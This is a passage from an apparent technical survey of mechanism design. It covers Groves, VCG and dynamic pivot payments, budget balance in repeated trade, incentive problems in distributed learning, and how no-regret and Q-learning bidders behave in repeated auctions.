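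Under Groves payments, learning the others' types gives an agent no reason to lie, because honesty is best whatever those types are. Payments that are only Bayesian truthful lack this protection, but they are the ones that can balance the budget in most problems. In the two-agent project under the expected-externality mechanism, for example, an agent who reports −1 pays ½ to one who reports 1. If agent 1 hears agent 2 report −1 before sending its own report, it should report 1 whatever its own type, because it then collects ½ and the project won't go ahead whichever it reports.

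Agent 2 can foresee this. If its value is −1 and it says so, it will certainly pay ½. If it reports 1 instead, half the time the project goes ahead and it loses 1, and half the time it receives ½. Its expected loss falls to ¼, so agent 2 lies too. The payments still sum to zero, but letting one agent report first has left neither with a reliable reason to be honest.

Extra information about other agents can only make the honesty requirement harder to meet. *Information About Other Players in Mechanism Design* (Yan, 2024) shows that any rule that is incentive compatible after agents learn more about each other was already incentive compatible before. Yan also finds that the information can eliminate bad equilibria that would otherwise exist alongside the intended one. A designer who only needs a good equilibrium to exist is safer hiding as much information as possible, but this is difficult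 in an algorithm that works by passing messages.

### When the algorithm misses the best outcome

Groves payments tie agent $i$'s payoff to the total value of the outcome. As Nisan and Ronen point out, the agent therefore has a reason to lie only if lying leads the algorithm to a better outcome. This can happen when the algorithm is approximate, but not when it is optimal.

Their example is a faulty auction that sells an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice can win by bidding just below Bob, Bob can respond by bidding lower still, and Carol may end up with the item. Nobody has a dominant strategy, and the result depends on what the bidders guess about each other.

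Under the exact Groves formula, Alice would receive $0.7 million if she bid honestly and lost, because her bid makes the algorithm choose Bob over Carol. Bidding below Bob would raise her payoff to $1 million. Her $0.3 million gain equals the group's loss from the algorithm's mistake.

Nisan and Ronen prove that hardly any approximate algorithm avoids this problem. In a combinatorial auction with VCG payments, an algorithm is truthful essentially only if it always finds the best outcome on some predetermined list. For example, selling all the items as one lot to whoever values the lot most is truthful and easy to compute, but with ten bidders and ten items it may achieve only a tenth of the possible value.

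If the list leaves out any allocation, the auction can also absurdly fail to give at least one item to the only bidder who wants it. This happens when each bidder wants exactly the items that the missing allocation would give it. No two bidders want the same item, yet the algorithm cannot satisfy them all.

For problems such as finding the cheapest route through a network, a truthful algorithm with VCG payments that ever misses the optimum can miss it by any amount. If it picks a route that is too expensive, and the cost of every link outside the cheapest route then rises, one owner at a time, the algorithm can't switch to the cheapest route at any step. If it did, the owner whose cost had just risen could have gained by exaggerating that cost earlier. So it has to keep choosing other routes, however expensive they become. Similarly, if a protocol with VCG payments has an ex post equilibrium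 that misses the optimum, it also has equilibria arbitrarily far from the optimum.

In *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham show that VCG-style payments also fail to ensure truthfulness with a greedy algorithm, and they devise other payments that restore it for a restricted class of bidders. All these results concern exact truthfulness, so they don't rule out the asymptotic incentive compatibility that Tanaka and colleagues proved for smooth problems.

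Nisan and Ronen's own remedy is to let agents help the algorithm openly. Along with its report, each agent may submit an *appeal*, a program that suggests different inputs for the algorithm. The centre tries all the suggestions and keeps the outcome with the greatest total reported value. Alice could then report $2 million honestly and ask the centre to check what would happen if she bid less. Under reasonable assumptions about what agents can work out, an agent with a suitable appeal knows of no situation where lying would serve it better.

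They also consider a version with many rounds, in which agents keep improving the allocation until nobody can improve it further. They can justify honesty there only for myopic agents, who ignore how their messages affect later rounds.

### Small gains over many rounds

A gain too small to matter in one round can become large if an agent can repeat it. An agent that gains 0.01 in each round gains 100 over 10,000 rounds. Chen and Wang argue that earlier payment schemes for *federated learning*, where a central server coordinates the training, have this flaw. These schemes limit what an agent can gain in each round, but the limit doesn't shrink, so the total can grow without bound.

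It is also not enough for the gain per round to shrink to zero. If the gain in round $t$ is $1/t$, the total grows without limit, reaching about 14 after a million rounds. If it is $1/t^2$, the total never exceeds 1.65. Tanaka and colleagues avoid the problem by settling all payments at the end, so an agent's total gain cannot exceed the final shortfall, however many rounds there are.

Checking whether an agent can gain by deviating in one round is much easier than checking every plan for deviating in many, so game theorists often rely on the *one-shot deviation principle*. In a game with finitely many rounds, if no agent can ever gain by breaking the rules once and then returning to them, no agent can gain by breaking them repeatedly. The principle also holds in infinite games where the distant future matters little, for instance because agents discount it.

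The check has to cover every history, including those where the agent has already been lying. Suppose agent 1, whose private mean is 10, sends gradients at estimates of 3, 4 and 4.5. The honest gradients are −14, −12 and −11. If it doubles only the middle one, it sends −14, −24 and −11, which no convex function could produce, so Zhong and Angeli's check would catch it. If it doubles all three, the gradients are consistent with a convex function and it passes. So a mechanism can deter an isolated lie mid-run and still fail to deter an agent that has lied from the start.

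The check also has to be exact, because if single-round deviations can gain up to $\varepsilon$, deviating in all $T$ rounds might gain up to $T\varepsilon$. A small $\varepsilon$ can therefore be misleading, as the mean-estimation example shows. For simplicity, suppose the five agents share one estimate, which starts at the true average, and each round moves it by 0.1 times their average gradient. If agent 1 doubles its gradient once, the estimate moves 4% of the way towards agent 1's own mean. Each honest round that follows removes a fifth of the remaining shift, so after ten rounds the estimate is only 0.4% of the way there. If agent 1 doubles its gradient in every round, the shift grows to 1/6 of the way (about 17%) and stays there.

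Agent 1 could still gain a little by lying only in the last round, but when step sizes shrink over time, as in Chen and Wang's example, that gain approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. In a long run, testing one round at a time would reveal almost no reason to lie, even though persistent lying cuts agent 1's squared error by 31%. Checking single rounds is enough only if they offer no gain after any history, or if the possible gains add up to a small total. Chen and Wang therefore bound both the total gain from persistent manipulation and the incentive to manipulate in a single round.

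### Convergence and honesty each assume the other

Chen and Wang note that almost all existing work on distributed learning assumes that agents update honestly. Proofs that these algorithms converge rely on that assumption. The proof that Groves payments make agents honest relies on the algorithm reaching the optimum, or at least getting close. If agents update dishonestly, the algorithm may not converge, and they may then have no reason to be honest.

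Manipulation can prevent convergence. In the shared-estimate example, suppose the step size is 0.3 instead of 0.1. If all agents are honest, each round multiplies the distance from the true average by $1 - 2(0.3) = 0.4$, so the estimate converges quickly. But each agent wants a larger multiplier than the others. If they all use 4, the factor becomes $1 - 2(4)(0.3) = -1.4$, so the estimate overshoots the average every round and ends up further from it each time.

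An equilibrium proof can avoid part of the circularity, because it may assume that all agents but one follow the rules. Tanaka and colleagues' proof, for example, requires the algorithm to converge only when all agents are honest. But if the payments leave every agent with a small incentive to deviate, all of them may deviate slightly at once, which the proof doesn't cover.

Even slight manipulation changes the algorithm's limit if it persists. If agent 1 multiplies its gradient by 1.01 in every round, the estimate settles about 0.2% of the way from the true average to agent 1's mean, and extra rounds don't correct it. The algorithm can reach the exact optimum only if the distortions fade as it runs. The designer also has to prove that they fade without assuming that the algorithm converges.

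Requirements for the two proofs can also conflict. Chen and Wang describe a federated learning scheme whose convergence proof needs the model's parameters to stay within a bounded region. The scheme also needs the updates almost never to hit the region's edge, which its designers could ensure only by letting the region grow with the number of rounds. Both conditions can hold for a fixed number of rounds, but not as that number goes to infinity, when the scheme's error would have to vanish. Chen and Wang instead use payments in every round to limit manipulation directly, then prove convergence for agents whose remaining distortions shrink over time.

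## Can payments balance when private information keeps arriving?

Agents who can adjust at every round also learn about each other and about their own preferences. *Dynamic mechanism design* studies this situation. Each agent's type can change from one round to the next, agents report their new types in every round, and the centre plans its decisions and payments for the whole run. Economists have extended both VCG payments and expected-externality payments to this setting, and the expected-externality payments still balance the budget exactly.

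In round $t$, agent $i$ has type $\theta_{i,t}$ and values the decision $x_t$ at $v_i(x_t, \theta_{i,t})$. Its next type depends on its current type, the decision and chance. Agents discount payoffs by a factor $\delta < 1$ per round. Let $W(\theta_t)$ be the greatest total value the group can expect from round $t$ onwards, and $W_{-i}(\theta_t)$ the most the others could expect if agent $i$ left for good at the start of round $t$.

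### The dynamic pivot mechanism

Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, charge each agent in every round for the loss that this round's decision causes the others, now and later. If $x^*$ is the efficient decision, the payment is

$$p_{i,t} = W_{-i}(\theta_t) - \Bigl[\sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x^*, \theta_{j,t}) + \delta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[W_{-i}(\theta_{t+1}) \mid x^*\bigr]\Bigr]$$

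The expression in brackets is what the others can expect if this round's decision is carried out and agent $i$ then leaves. If $i$ stays and affects later decisions, it pays for those effects when they occur.

*Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2017) gives an example with an item that the centre can sell either today or tomorrow. The item is worth 50 to bidder 1. Bidder 2 will learn tomorrow whether it is worth 100 or nothing to them, with equal chances, and the discount factor $\delta$ is 0.9. Selling today yields an expected value of 50, whoever wins. Waiting yields $0.9 \times 75 = 67.5$, because the item can go to bidder 2 if it turns out to be worth 100 to them and to bidder 1 otherwise. So the centre waits, and each bidder pays 5 today without getting anything. If either bidder were absent, the other would get the item today, and a day's delay reduces its expected value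 to that other bidder from 50 to 45. Tomorrow, either bidder 2 wins and pays 50 or bidder 1 wins and pays nothing.

The mechanism also covers some problems in which agents learn by doing. Suppose three firms compete every month for a licence, and a firm can discover what the licence is worth to it only by holding it. The centre has to choose between giving the licence to the firm that looks best now and trying another firm to learn its value. Firm 1 knows that the licence is worth 95 a month to it, and firm 2 knows that it is worth 50. For firm 3 it is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and holding it for a month would reveal which. With $\delta = 0.9$, firm 1 should hold the licence, and it pays 72.5 a month. This is more than the 50 that either rival expects from the coming month because, without firm 1, the centre could try firm 3 first and fall back on firm 2 if the licence proved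 worthless to firm 3.

### Why honesty is best, and when it isn't

Suppose everyone will be honest from the next round on, so that agent $i$ can expect $W - W_{-i}$ from then onwards. Adding this to its value in the current round and subtracting its payment gives

$$\sum_j v_j(x_t, \theta_{j,t}) + \delta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[W(\theta_{t+1}) \mid x_t\bigr] - W_{-i}(\theta_t)$$

As with one-shot Groves payments, this is the group's total value minus a term that $i$'s current report can't affect, so $i$ does best by reporting honestly. By the one-shot deviation principle, lying repeatedly does no better. Agent $i$ also can't gain by lowering later values of $W_{-i}$, as robot 1 did with $h_1$, because a decision that lowers $W_{-i}$ tomorrow raises $i$'s payment today by the same discounted amount.

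Bergemann and Välimäki call this standard *periodic ex post* incentive compatibility. After any history, and whatever the others' current types, honest reporting is best for each agent if the others are honest from then on. An agent may still regret its report when new information arrives later. The proof assumes that agents' types evolve independently, apart from the effects of the centre's decisions. If agent $i$'s type helped predict the others' future types, agent $i$'s report would affect the estimate of $W_{-i}(\theta_t)$.

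Honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. If bidder 2 were going to claim a value of 100 tomorrow regardless, an honest bidder 1 would pay 5 today and get nothing. By reporting 90 instead, bidder 1 could make the centre sell immediately. It would then pay 50 for an item worth 50 to it and break even, so lying would save it 5.

The budget behaves much as it does in a single round. Trade still leaves a deficit, but if the others could choose all the same decisions without agent $i$, the centre runs a surplus or breaks even in every round. In the example, it collects 10 before anyone has received anything. Yoon (2021), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, shows that the uniqueness of Groves payments carries over to dynamic problems. A designer can still move payments between rounds without changing their present value. But Bergemann and Välimäki show that only the pivot payments are left if preferences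 can vary enough, participation is voluntary in every round, and agents who no longer affect any decision must stop paying and receiving money.

### Why expected-externality payments fail after the first round

Expected-externality payments depend on beliefs held before anyone reports. As the two-agent project showed, an agent who hears another's report first may no longer want to report honestly. The same is true of agents who have watched earlier rounds.

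Suppose a supplier can deliver one unit to a buyer in each of two rounds, without discounting. The supplier's cost per unit is either 2 or 6, with equal probability, and the supplier knows which from the start. Everyone knows that the buyer values a unit at 4 in round 1. In round 2 the value will be 4 or 10, with equal probability, and only the buyer will know which. Delivery is efficient in round 1 only if the cost is 2, and in round 2 unless the cost is 6 and the value is 4. So the buyer can tell the supplier's cost from whether a unit arrives in round 1.

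In round 2, the buyer pays the average cost that its report imposes on the supplier. Reporting 10 always leads to a delivery, at an average cost of 4. Reporting 4 leads to a delivery only if the cost is 2, so the average cost is 1. The buyer therefore pays 3 more for reporting 10 than for reporting 4. The buyer would report honestly if it knew nothing about the supplier's cost, but it does know the cost. If the cost is 2, the unit is delivered whichever value the buyer reports, so the buyer reports 4 whatever its true value and saves 3. If the cost is 6, a buyer with a value of 4 can get the unit for an extra 3 by reporting 10, and the supplier spends 6 to deliver something worth 4.

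Recalculating the buyer's payment from the supplier's reported cost restores the buyer's incentive to report truthfully, but gives the supplier a new reason to exaggerate its cost. After a reported cost of 2, the buyer would pay 2 whatever it reported. After a reported cost of 6, it would pay 6 for reporting 10 and nothing for reporting 4. A balanced budget requires this money to go to the supplier, who would therefore expect to receive 2 after reporting a cost of 2 and 3 after reporting a cost of 6.

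### Paying only for changes

In *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, Athey and Segal (2013) construct payments that solve both problems. Each agent receives a payment equal to the change its latest report makes in the others' expected value, relative to what was expected from earlier reports.

After reporting a cost of 6, the supplier expects a cost of 3 in round 2, since the buyer will want the unit half the time. If the buyer reports 10, the expected cost rises to 6, so the buyer pays 3. If the buyer reports 4, the expected cost falls to zero, so the buyer receives 3. The payments for the two reports still differ by 6, which gives the buyer a reason to report truthfully. But they now average zero, so the supplier can't expect to gain from them by reporting one cost instead of the other. After a reported cost of 2, the buyer's report doesn't change the supplier's expected cost, so the buyer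 neither pays nor receives anything.

The supplier's report works the same way. If the cost is 2, the buyer can expect a value of 11 over the two rounds, and if it is 6, the buyer can expect 5. Before the report, the buyer's expected value is the average of these, 8. The supplier therefore receives 3 for reporting a cost of 2 and pays 3 for reporting a cost of 6.

| True cost | Reported cost | Supplier receives for its report | Expected production cost | Supplier's total |
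|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 6 | −3 | 1 | −4 |
| 6 | 6 | −3 | 3 | −6 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 12 | −9 |

Honesty is better by 3 in both cases. The supplier still loses money in every row, but a fixed fee can correct this without changing anyone's incentives. If the buyer pays an extra 3 in each round, an honest supplier ends up with 5 or 0, the buyer expects to gain 2, and neither would do better by quitting before either round.

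In general, let $V_{-i}$ be the discounted total value that the others get under the efficient policy. In round $t$, agent $i$ receives

$$\gamma_{i,t} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_{-i} \mid \hat\theta_{i,t},\ \text{past reports}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_{-i} \mid \text{past reports}\bigr]$$

and the other agents pay for it in equal shares, so the payments sum to zero in every round. Each $\gamma_{j,t}$ averages zero if agent $j$ is honest, whatever agent $i$ has said before, so $i$ can't profit from the others' payments. And over the whole run, the changes that $i$'s own reports make add up, on average, to the others' total value minus what they could expect at the start. Agent $i$ therefore wants to maximise the total value for everyone, as it would under Groves payments.

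This mechanism, the *balanced team mechanism*, is efficient, and its payments balance exactly. As in the one-round version, honest reporting is only a Bayesian equilibrium, and some agents may not want to take part. A fixed fee was enough to get the supplier and the buyer to take part because only the supplier had private information when they made their agreement.

### When repetition makes trade possible

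If both sides have private information from the start, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out efficient, voluntary and unsubsidised trade between two people who meet once. Skrzypacz and Toikka (2015), in *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade*, worked out exactly when repeated meetings overturn it. Let $Y$ be the gain from efficient trade, as a discounted average per round. Provided types vary smoothly enough, such trade is possible if and only if

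$$\min_{\text{buyer's types}} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{buyer's type}] + \min_{\text{seller's types}} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{seller's type}] \ \geq\ \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

where each type is what a trader knows at the start. As in Krishna and Perry's test for a single round, the condition holds if the fees that the most pessimistic buyer and seller would accept cover the deficit that Groves payments leave, which is $\mathbb{E}[Y]$.

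Suppose both traders' values lie between 0 and 1 and change at random every round. A buyer with a value of 0 this round still expects the usual gains from the next round on, worth $\delta\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$. So does a seller with a value of 1, and the condition becomes $2\delta \geq 1$. Traders who value the next round at least half as much as the current one can therefore trade efficiently without a subsidy.

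It gets harder when values persist. Suppose that in each round the buyer's value changes with probability $\rho_B$ and the seller's with probability $\rho_S$, and otherwise stays the same. The condition is then

$$\sqrt{\rho_B\,\rho_S} \ \geq\ \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

With $\delta$ at 0.9, each value has to change about once every nine rounds on average. If one trader's value changes more often, the other's can change less often. For example, if the buyer's value changes in half of all rounds, the seller's only has to change in 2.5% of them. If either value never changes, no $\delta$ below 1 is high enough.

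Trading more often therefore helps less than being more patient. If the traders meet every day instead of every year, they discount less between meetings, but their values also change less. Skrzypacz and Toikka find that, in the limit of very frequent trading, efficient trade without a subsidy requires the geometric mean of the rates at which the two traders' values change to be at least their discount rate. For example, traders who discount at 10% a year and whose values change once every 20 years can't trade efficiently without a subsidy even if they meet every second.

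Private information about the future can make it harder to balance payments than private information about the present. In one of Skrzypacz and Toikka's examples, values change every round, but each trader also knows privately whether its own tend to be high or low. A buyer whose values tend to be as low as the example allows expects only half the average gain in later rounds, and so does a seller whose costs tend to be equally high. If such traders are possible, their two fees together can never quite cover the deficit, however patient everyone is. If values follow an unbounded bell curve and drift back towards their average, the traders need a subsidy as large as the whole expected gain from trade.

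### Balance and voluntary participation in every round

Under Skrzypacz and Toikka's condition, a designer can balance the budget in every round if the traders decide only once, at the start, whether to take part. Alternatively, the traders can be free to leave after any round if the budget only has to balance on average over the whole run. Balancing the budget in every round while also leaving the traders free to leave is harder. If the run has a known last round in which both traders might still have private information that matters, that round is a one-shot trade with no future gains to draw on, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to it.

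*Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (Lamba, 2022) gives a complete test for meeting both demands when each trader has finitely many types. In each round, the centre charges both traders the largest fees that their most pessimistic types would accept, then runs an ordinary VCG mechanism. Efficient trade is possible if and only if, after every history, the centre expects to at least break even from then on. Unless types are permanent, this condition holds when the traders are patient enough, though for any fixed level of patience it can fail if types are persistent enough.

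In one of Lamba's examples, the buyer's value is 1 or 0.05, the seller's cost is 0.95 or 0, all are equally likely in every round, and $\delta$ is 0.95. Each trader pays a fee of about 0.225 per round. The fees raise 0.45 and the VCG payments lose 0.2 on average, so the centre runs a surplus. A single fee at the start would have to be 20 times as large, which matters if the traders don't have the cash. Yoon (2015), in *On budget balance of the dynamic pivot mechanism*, similarly adds fixed fees to the dynamic pivot mechanism and shows that the budget then balances on average if agents are patient and their types keep mixing. Such fees can fail under the assumption of varied preferences behind Bergemann and Välimäki's uniqueness result, because it allows for an agent who will never again care about any decision and so won't pay.

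If the centre acts as an intermediary that can save and lend, honest reporting in Lamba's mechanism is periodic ex post incentive compatible, so a trader gains nothing by learning the other's current type before reporting. If the same test holds, the traders can also balance the budget exactly in every round without the intermediary, but honest reporting is then only Bayesian incentive compatible, so a trader who learned the other's report could gain by lying.

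Hiding information doesn't always solve the problem either. If the budget must balance exactly, and traders see only their payments and whether they traded, then payments that reveal nothing beyond whether a trade happened must set the same price for every trade in a given round. In Lamba's example, a buyer with a value of 0.05 needs a price of at most 0.05, while a seller with a cost of 0.95 needs at least 0.95. No single price works for both, although each can be part of a worthwhile trade.

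### What the centre and the agents need to know

The centre has to calculate the expected values that set the payments in these mechanisms. To do so, the centre and the agents must all know the probability of every possible change in each agent's type. The centre must also find the best policy for the entire run and, for pivot payments, the best policy without each agent. Most problems lack the shortcut available in the licence problem, where the centre can score each firm separately and pick the highest score. With ten agents who each have ten possible types, a general plan has to cover 10 billion combinations.

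If the centre gets the probabilities wrong, Athey and Segal's payments still sum to zero, but they may not keep agents honest.

The agents must also look ahead. Bidder 1 pays 5 today because waiting gives it a chance to get the item for free tomorrow. If it considered only today's payoff, it would report a value of 0. The centre would then sell to bidder 2 immediately, and bidder 1 would save 5 but give up a net expected gain of 17.5. An algorithm that adjusts its reports based on immediate rewards could easily make this mistake.

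Learning algorithms seldom meet these requirements. The firms competing for the licence are learning, but they start from known probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule, so the centre can work out in advance how their beliefs might develop. The agents in Chen and Wang's distributed training don't know the distribution of their own data. To calculate how one agent's gradient changes the others' expected value, the centre would need to know their objectives and predict the rest of the training run, and being able to do that would make the training largely unnecessary.

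Training also tends to lack the fresh private information that lets repeated trade combine a balanced budget with voluntary participation. A new batch of data changes an agent's gradient estimate, but the model the agent wants depends on the underlying distribution, which usually stays the same. This is closer to the case of permanent types, where adding rounds doesn't make it easier to achieve both.

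## Do learning agents end up bidding truthfully?

The dynamic mechanisms need agents who know the odds of every future change and plan ahead. Many automated bidders do neither, and instead try different bids and favour the ones that have worked well so far. Some standard learning algorithms never settle on truthful bidding even in a repeated second-price auction, which is a fresh VCG mechanism in every round. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in each round of that auction if values stay the same and the bidders don't try to influence one another's later bids.

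### Learning without regret

An agent's *regret* after $T$ rounds is the average payoff of the best fixed bid in hindsight, minus the average payoff the agent actually got:

$$R_i = \max_b \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(b, b_{-i,t}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(b_{i,t}, b_{-i,t})$$

Here $b_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s bid in round $t$, $b_{-i,t}$ the others' bids, and $u_i$ agent $i$'s payoff from one round. A *no-regret learner* is an algorithm whose regret vanishes as $T$ grows, whatever the others do.

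*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why this takes some randomness. If an algorithm always chooses the bid with the best record, an opponent can predict that bid and make sure it earns nothing in each round. The *multiplicative-weights* algorithm instead chooses bid $b$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\eta U_b}$, where $U_b$ is the total that $b$ would have earned so far and $\eta$ is the *learning rate*. With $k$ possible bids, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a well-chosen learning rate, its expected regret after $T$ rounds is at most $2\sqrt{\ln k / T}$. For 20 bids, that is about 0.035 after 10,000 rounds and 0.0035 after a million.

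If every agent is a no-regret learner, the long-run pattern of their bids approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution over combinations of bids in which no agent could do better on average by committing to a fixed bid. The bids may be correlated because the agents all respond to the same history.

Honest bidding in a second-price auction is an equilibrium in which no bidder has regret, but there are many others. Suppose two bidders value an item at 1 and 0.5, and the first always bids 0.9 while the second always bids 0. The first bidder gets the item for free and cannot improve on that. The second could win only by paying 0.9 for something worth 0.5 to them. Neither has any regret, though the price is 0 instead of the 0.5 that honest bidding would produce. The centre therefore can't predict the bids just from knowing that the bidders have no regret.

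### The losing bidder stops learning

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, worked out how multiplicative-weights bidders behave in this auction when they choose from a grid of bids and never bid above their own value. With values of 1 and 0.5, the high bidder soon learns to bid above 0.5, and after that it always wins. The price it pays doesn't depend on which winning bid it makes, so in the long run its bids spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The low bidder's bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5, with slightly more weight on the higher ones. The winner pays about 0.27 on average, a little over half the 0.5 it would pay if both bid truthfully.

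Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the same thing happens for any two different values. The low bidder's honest bid never does worse than its other bids, so the probability of an honest bid never falls. If the high bidder bids less than the low bidder's value, it misses a profitable purchase whenever the low bidder bids honestly, so its algorithm gives such bids less and less weight. It makes only a limited number of them over the whole run, and the low bidder could have won only in those rounds. In every other round, all the low bidder's bids earn nothing, so its algorithm doesn't learn to favour one over another, and the probabilities stay roughly where the early rounds left them. The low bidder has no regret either, because honest bidding would have earned it nothing in those rounds.

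A smaller version of the auction has an exact solution. Let the high bidder choose between 1 and 0.25, and the low bidder between its honest bid of 0.5 and a bid of 0. Both start by choosing at random. The low bidder's honest bid earns 0.25 more than its false one when the high bidder bids 0.25, and they earn the same when the high bidder bids 1. Suppose both algorithms learn slowly and the low bidder's learning rate is $r$ times the high bidder's. In the long run, the low bidder underbids with probability

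$$2^{-(1 + r/2)}$$

If the bidders learn equally fast, the low bidder underbids 35% of the time, however long the auctions go on. This falls to 12.5% if the low bidder learns four times as fast, and to 1.6% if it learns ten times as fast.

Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) proved in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* that in nearly all deterministic truthful auctions, the losing bidder keeps underbidding on average unless it learns faster than the winner. In a second-price auction, the loser learns to bid truthfully if the ratio of its learning rate to the winner's grows without limit as the run gets longer. But designers of bidding software can't rely on this, because they would have to know in advance which bidder will have the lower value.

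### Lying to your own software

Advertisers often tell a program what an ad slot is worth to them and let it do the bidding. Suppose one user values an item at 0.4, and the other values it at 0.5 and tells their program so. If the first user is honest too, their program almost always loses. If they instead tell it that the item is worth 1, it behaves like the high bidder above and always wins, even though its user values the item less. The average price is about 0.27, so that user gains about 0.13 per auction.

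Green and Laffont's theorem implies that honesty had to fail here. The auction and the two programs together form a direct mechanism, with the users' reports as its input. This mechanism gives the item to the user who reports the higher value, but charges the winner only about half of the other user's report. By the theorem, honest reporting would be a dominant strategy only if the winner paid the full amount of that report.

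Kolumbus and Nisan find that the user who reports the higher value does best by exaggerating as much as possible, unless the other user's report is so high that winning costs too much. The users' game has many equilibria, with no obvious way to choose among them. The effect should be weaker in real ad auctions, which may have many bidders whose values vary, but Kolumbus and Nisan say it is far from clear that the lost revenue is small.

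Underbidding roughly halves the surplus, which might appeal to a group that owns the item jointly, but the group can't count on this reduction when users have a reason to lie to their programs. Rebates like Cavallo's don't help the low bidder learn, because they depend only on the others' bids. They add the same amount to the payoff of every bid the low bidder could have made, so its algorithm's choices don't change.

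### First-price auctions

Honest bidding earns nothing in a first-price auction, because the winner pays their own bid. But when Kolumbus and Nisan ran the same two learners in this format, the learner with the higher value won almost every time and paid close to 0.5, the price honest bidding would have produced in a second-price auction.

In a first-price auction, unlike a second-price one, the winner saves money by bidding less. Its bids fall until they barely beat the low bidder's. If they drop below the low bidder's value of 0.5, the low bidder can win at a profit, which pushes its algorithm toward higher bids. A second-price auction doesn't put this pressure on the loser. For the users, the programs have turned a first-price auction into a second-price one, so users do best to tell their programs their true values.

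The proof covers *mean-based* learners, which rarely choose a bid whose past results are much worse than another's, and it assumes that the pattern of bids settles down. With other no-regret learners, the seller could earn much less. Suppose two bidders both value the item at 1 and always bid the same amount, choosing 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often. Each wins half the time and earns 0.271 on average. No fixed bid would earn more than 0.27, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and its average price is only 0.46.

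A stricter learning standard, no *swap regret*, rules such patterns out. A bidder meets it if it couldn't have gained by replacing every instance of one of its bids with another bid. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) shows that if every bidder learns this way, the average price ends up at worst slightly below the second-highest value. The number of rounds needed to guarantee this grows with the fifth power of the number of bid levels, so going from 10 levels to 100 multiplies it by 100,000, though the paper's simulations converge faster. In a second-price auction, the stricter standard would make no difference, because the low bidder there already has no swap regret.

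First-price rules don't always lead users to report their values truthfully, though. Kolumbus and Nisan also studied auctions in which two users with the same value per click compete for two ad slots, one of which gets twice as many clicks as the other. In equilibrium, one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other reports about 54% of their true value. Together, the users keep 89% of the total value, and the seller gets 11%.

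### What brings honest bidding back

*Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) proves that mean-based learners come to bid truthfully in second-price auctions and in VCG auctions of several ad slots. In the model, each bidder draws a new value every round and keeps a separate record for each value it might have. The highest value among a bidder's rivals can be any level on the grid. All bidders begin with a long exploration phase in which they bid at random.

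Kolumbus and Nisan's model has neither of these features, since its bidders have fixed values and start learning immediately, with no exploration phase. In both cases, whether the low bidder learns to bid truthfully depends on how often it faces a rival bid below its own value, because underbidding can lower its payoff only in those rounds. Without changing values or an exploration phase, such rounds soon stop occurring.

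Redrawing the values is enough to make multiplicative-weights bidders learn to bid truthfully. On a grid of ten bids, each bidder starts with at least a one-in-ten probability of bidding truthfully, and that probability never falls. Since rivals keep bidding truthfully some of the time and their values can be at any level, every possible rival bid keeps occurring. The probability of each false bid therefore keeps falling relative to that of the truthful bid, and goes to zero.

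Exploration can also be enough if it lasts much longer than $1/\eta$ rounds. In the small example with two bids each and a learning rate of $\eta = 0.01$, the low bidder's honest bid is only about 13% more likely than its false one after 100 rounds of random bidding. After 10,000 rounds, it is more than 250,000 times as likely, and the high bidder's later dominance can't undo this. Programs usually use a smaller learning rate in longer runs, so the exploration phase has to get longer too.

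In the proof by Feng and colleagues, honest bids gain an early lead during exploration and keep it because the bidders' values keep changing. For two bidders with ten equally likely values, their formula requires about 6 million rounds of exploration to guarantee honest bids 96% of the time in the long run. In their simulations, bidders learned much faster than the theory predicts.

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on whether the ranking of the bidders stays the same. If it does, the auctioneer can supply the missing randomness. For example, the auctioneer could occasionally skip the auction and offer the item to a randomly chosen bidder at a random price, selling it if their bid is at least that high. Underbidders would then miss some offers priced below what the item is worth to them, whatever the other bidder did. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that mean-based learners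 come to bid truthfully whenever every false bid is strictly worse than a truthful one, and that making such random offers occasionally is enough to ensure this.

The random offers sometimes give the item to the wrong bidder, so the centre must weigh faster learning against efficiency. If it uses the same rules throughout, its total revenue loss over $T$ rounds, compared with truthful bidding in a second-price auction, grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. If it starts with a strictly truthful auction and switches to an ordinary second-price auction at a time fixed in advance, the loss grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the losses are about 32,000 and 1,000 respectively.

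### Q-learning bidders

*Q-learning* is a simpler method that estimates what each possible bid is worth, now and in later rounds. It usually picks the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. After each round, the basic version updates only the estimate for the bid it made.

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two such bidders who both value the item at 1 and can bid 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95. They ran each experiment 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run. Their results are almost the reverse of those for multiplicative weights:

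| Learners | Values | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights (Kolumbus and Nisan) | Fixed at 1 and 0.5 | Average price about 0.27 | Average price close to 0.5 |
| Mean-based, after exploration (Feng and colleagues) | Redrawn every round | Honest bids | Bids of about half the value, the standard equilibrium for two bidders with uniform values |
| Q-learning (Banchio and Skrzypacz) | Both fixed at 1 | Average price 0.95 | Average price 0.24 |

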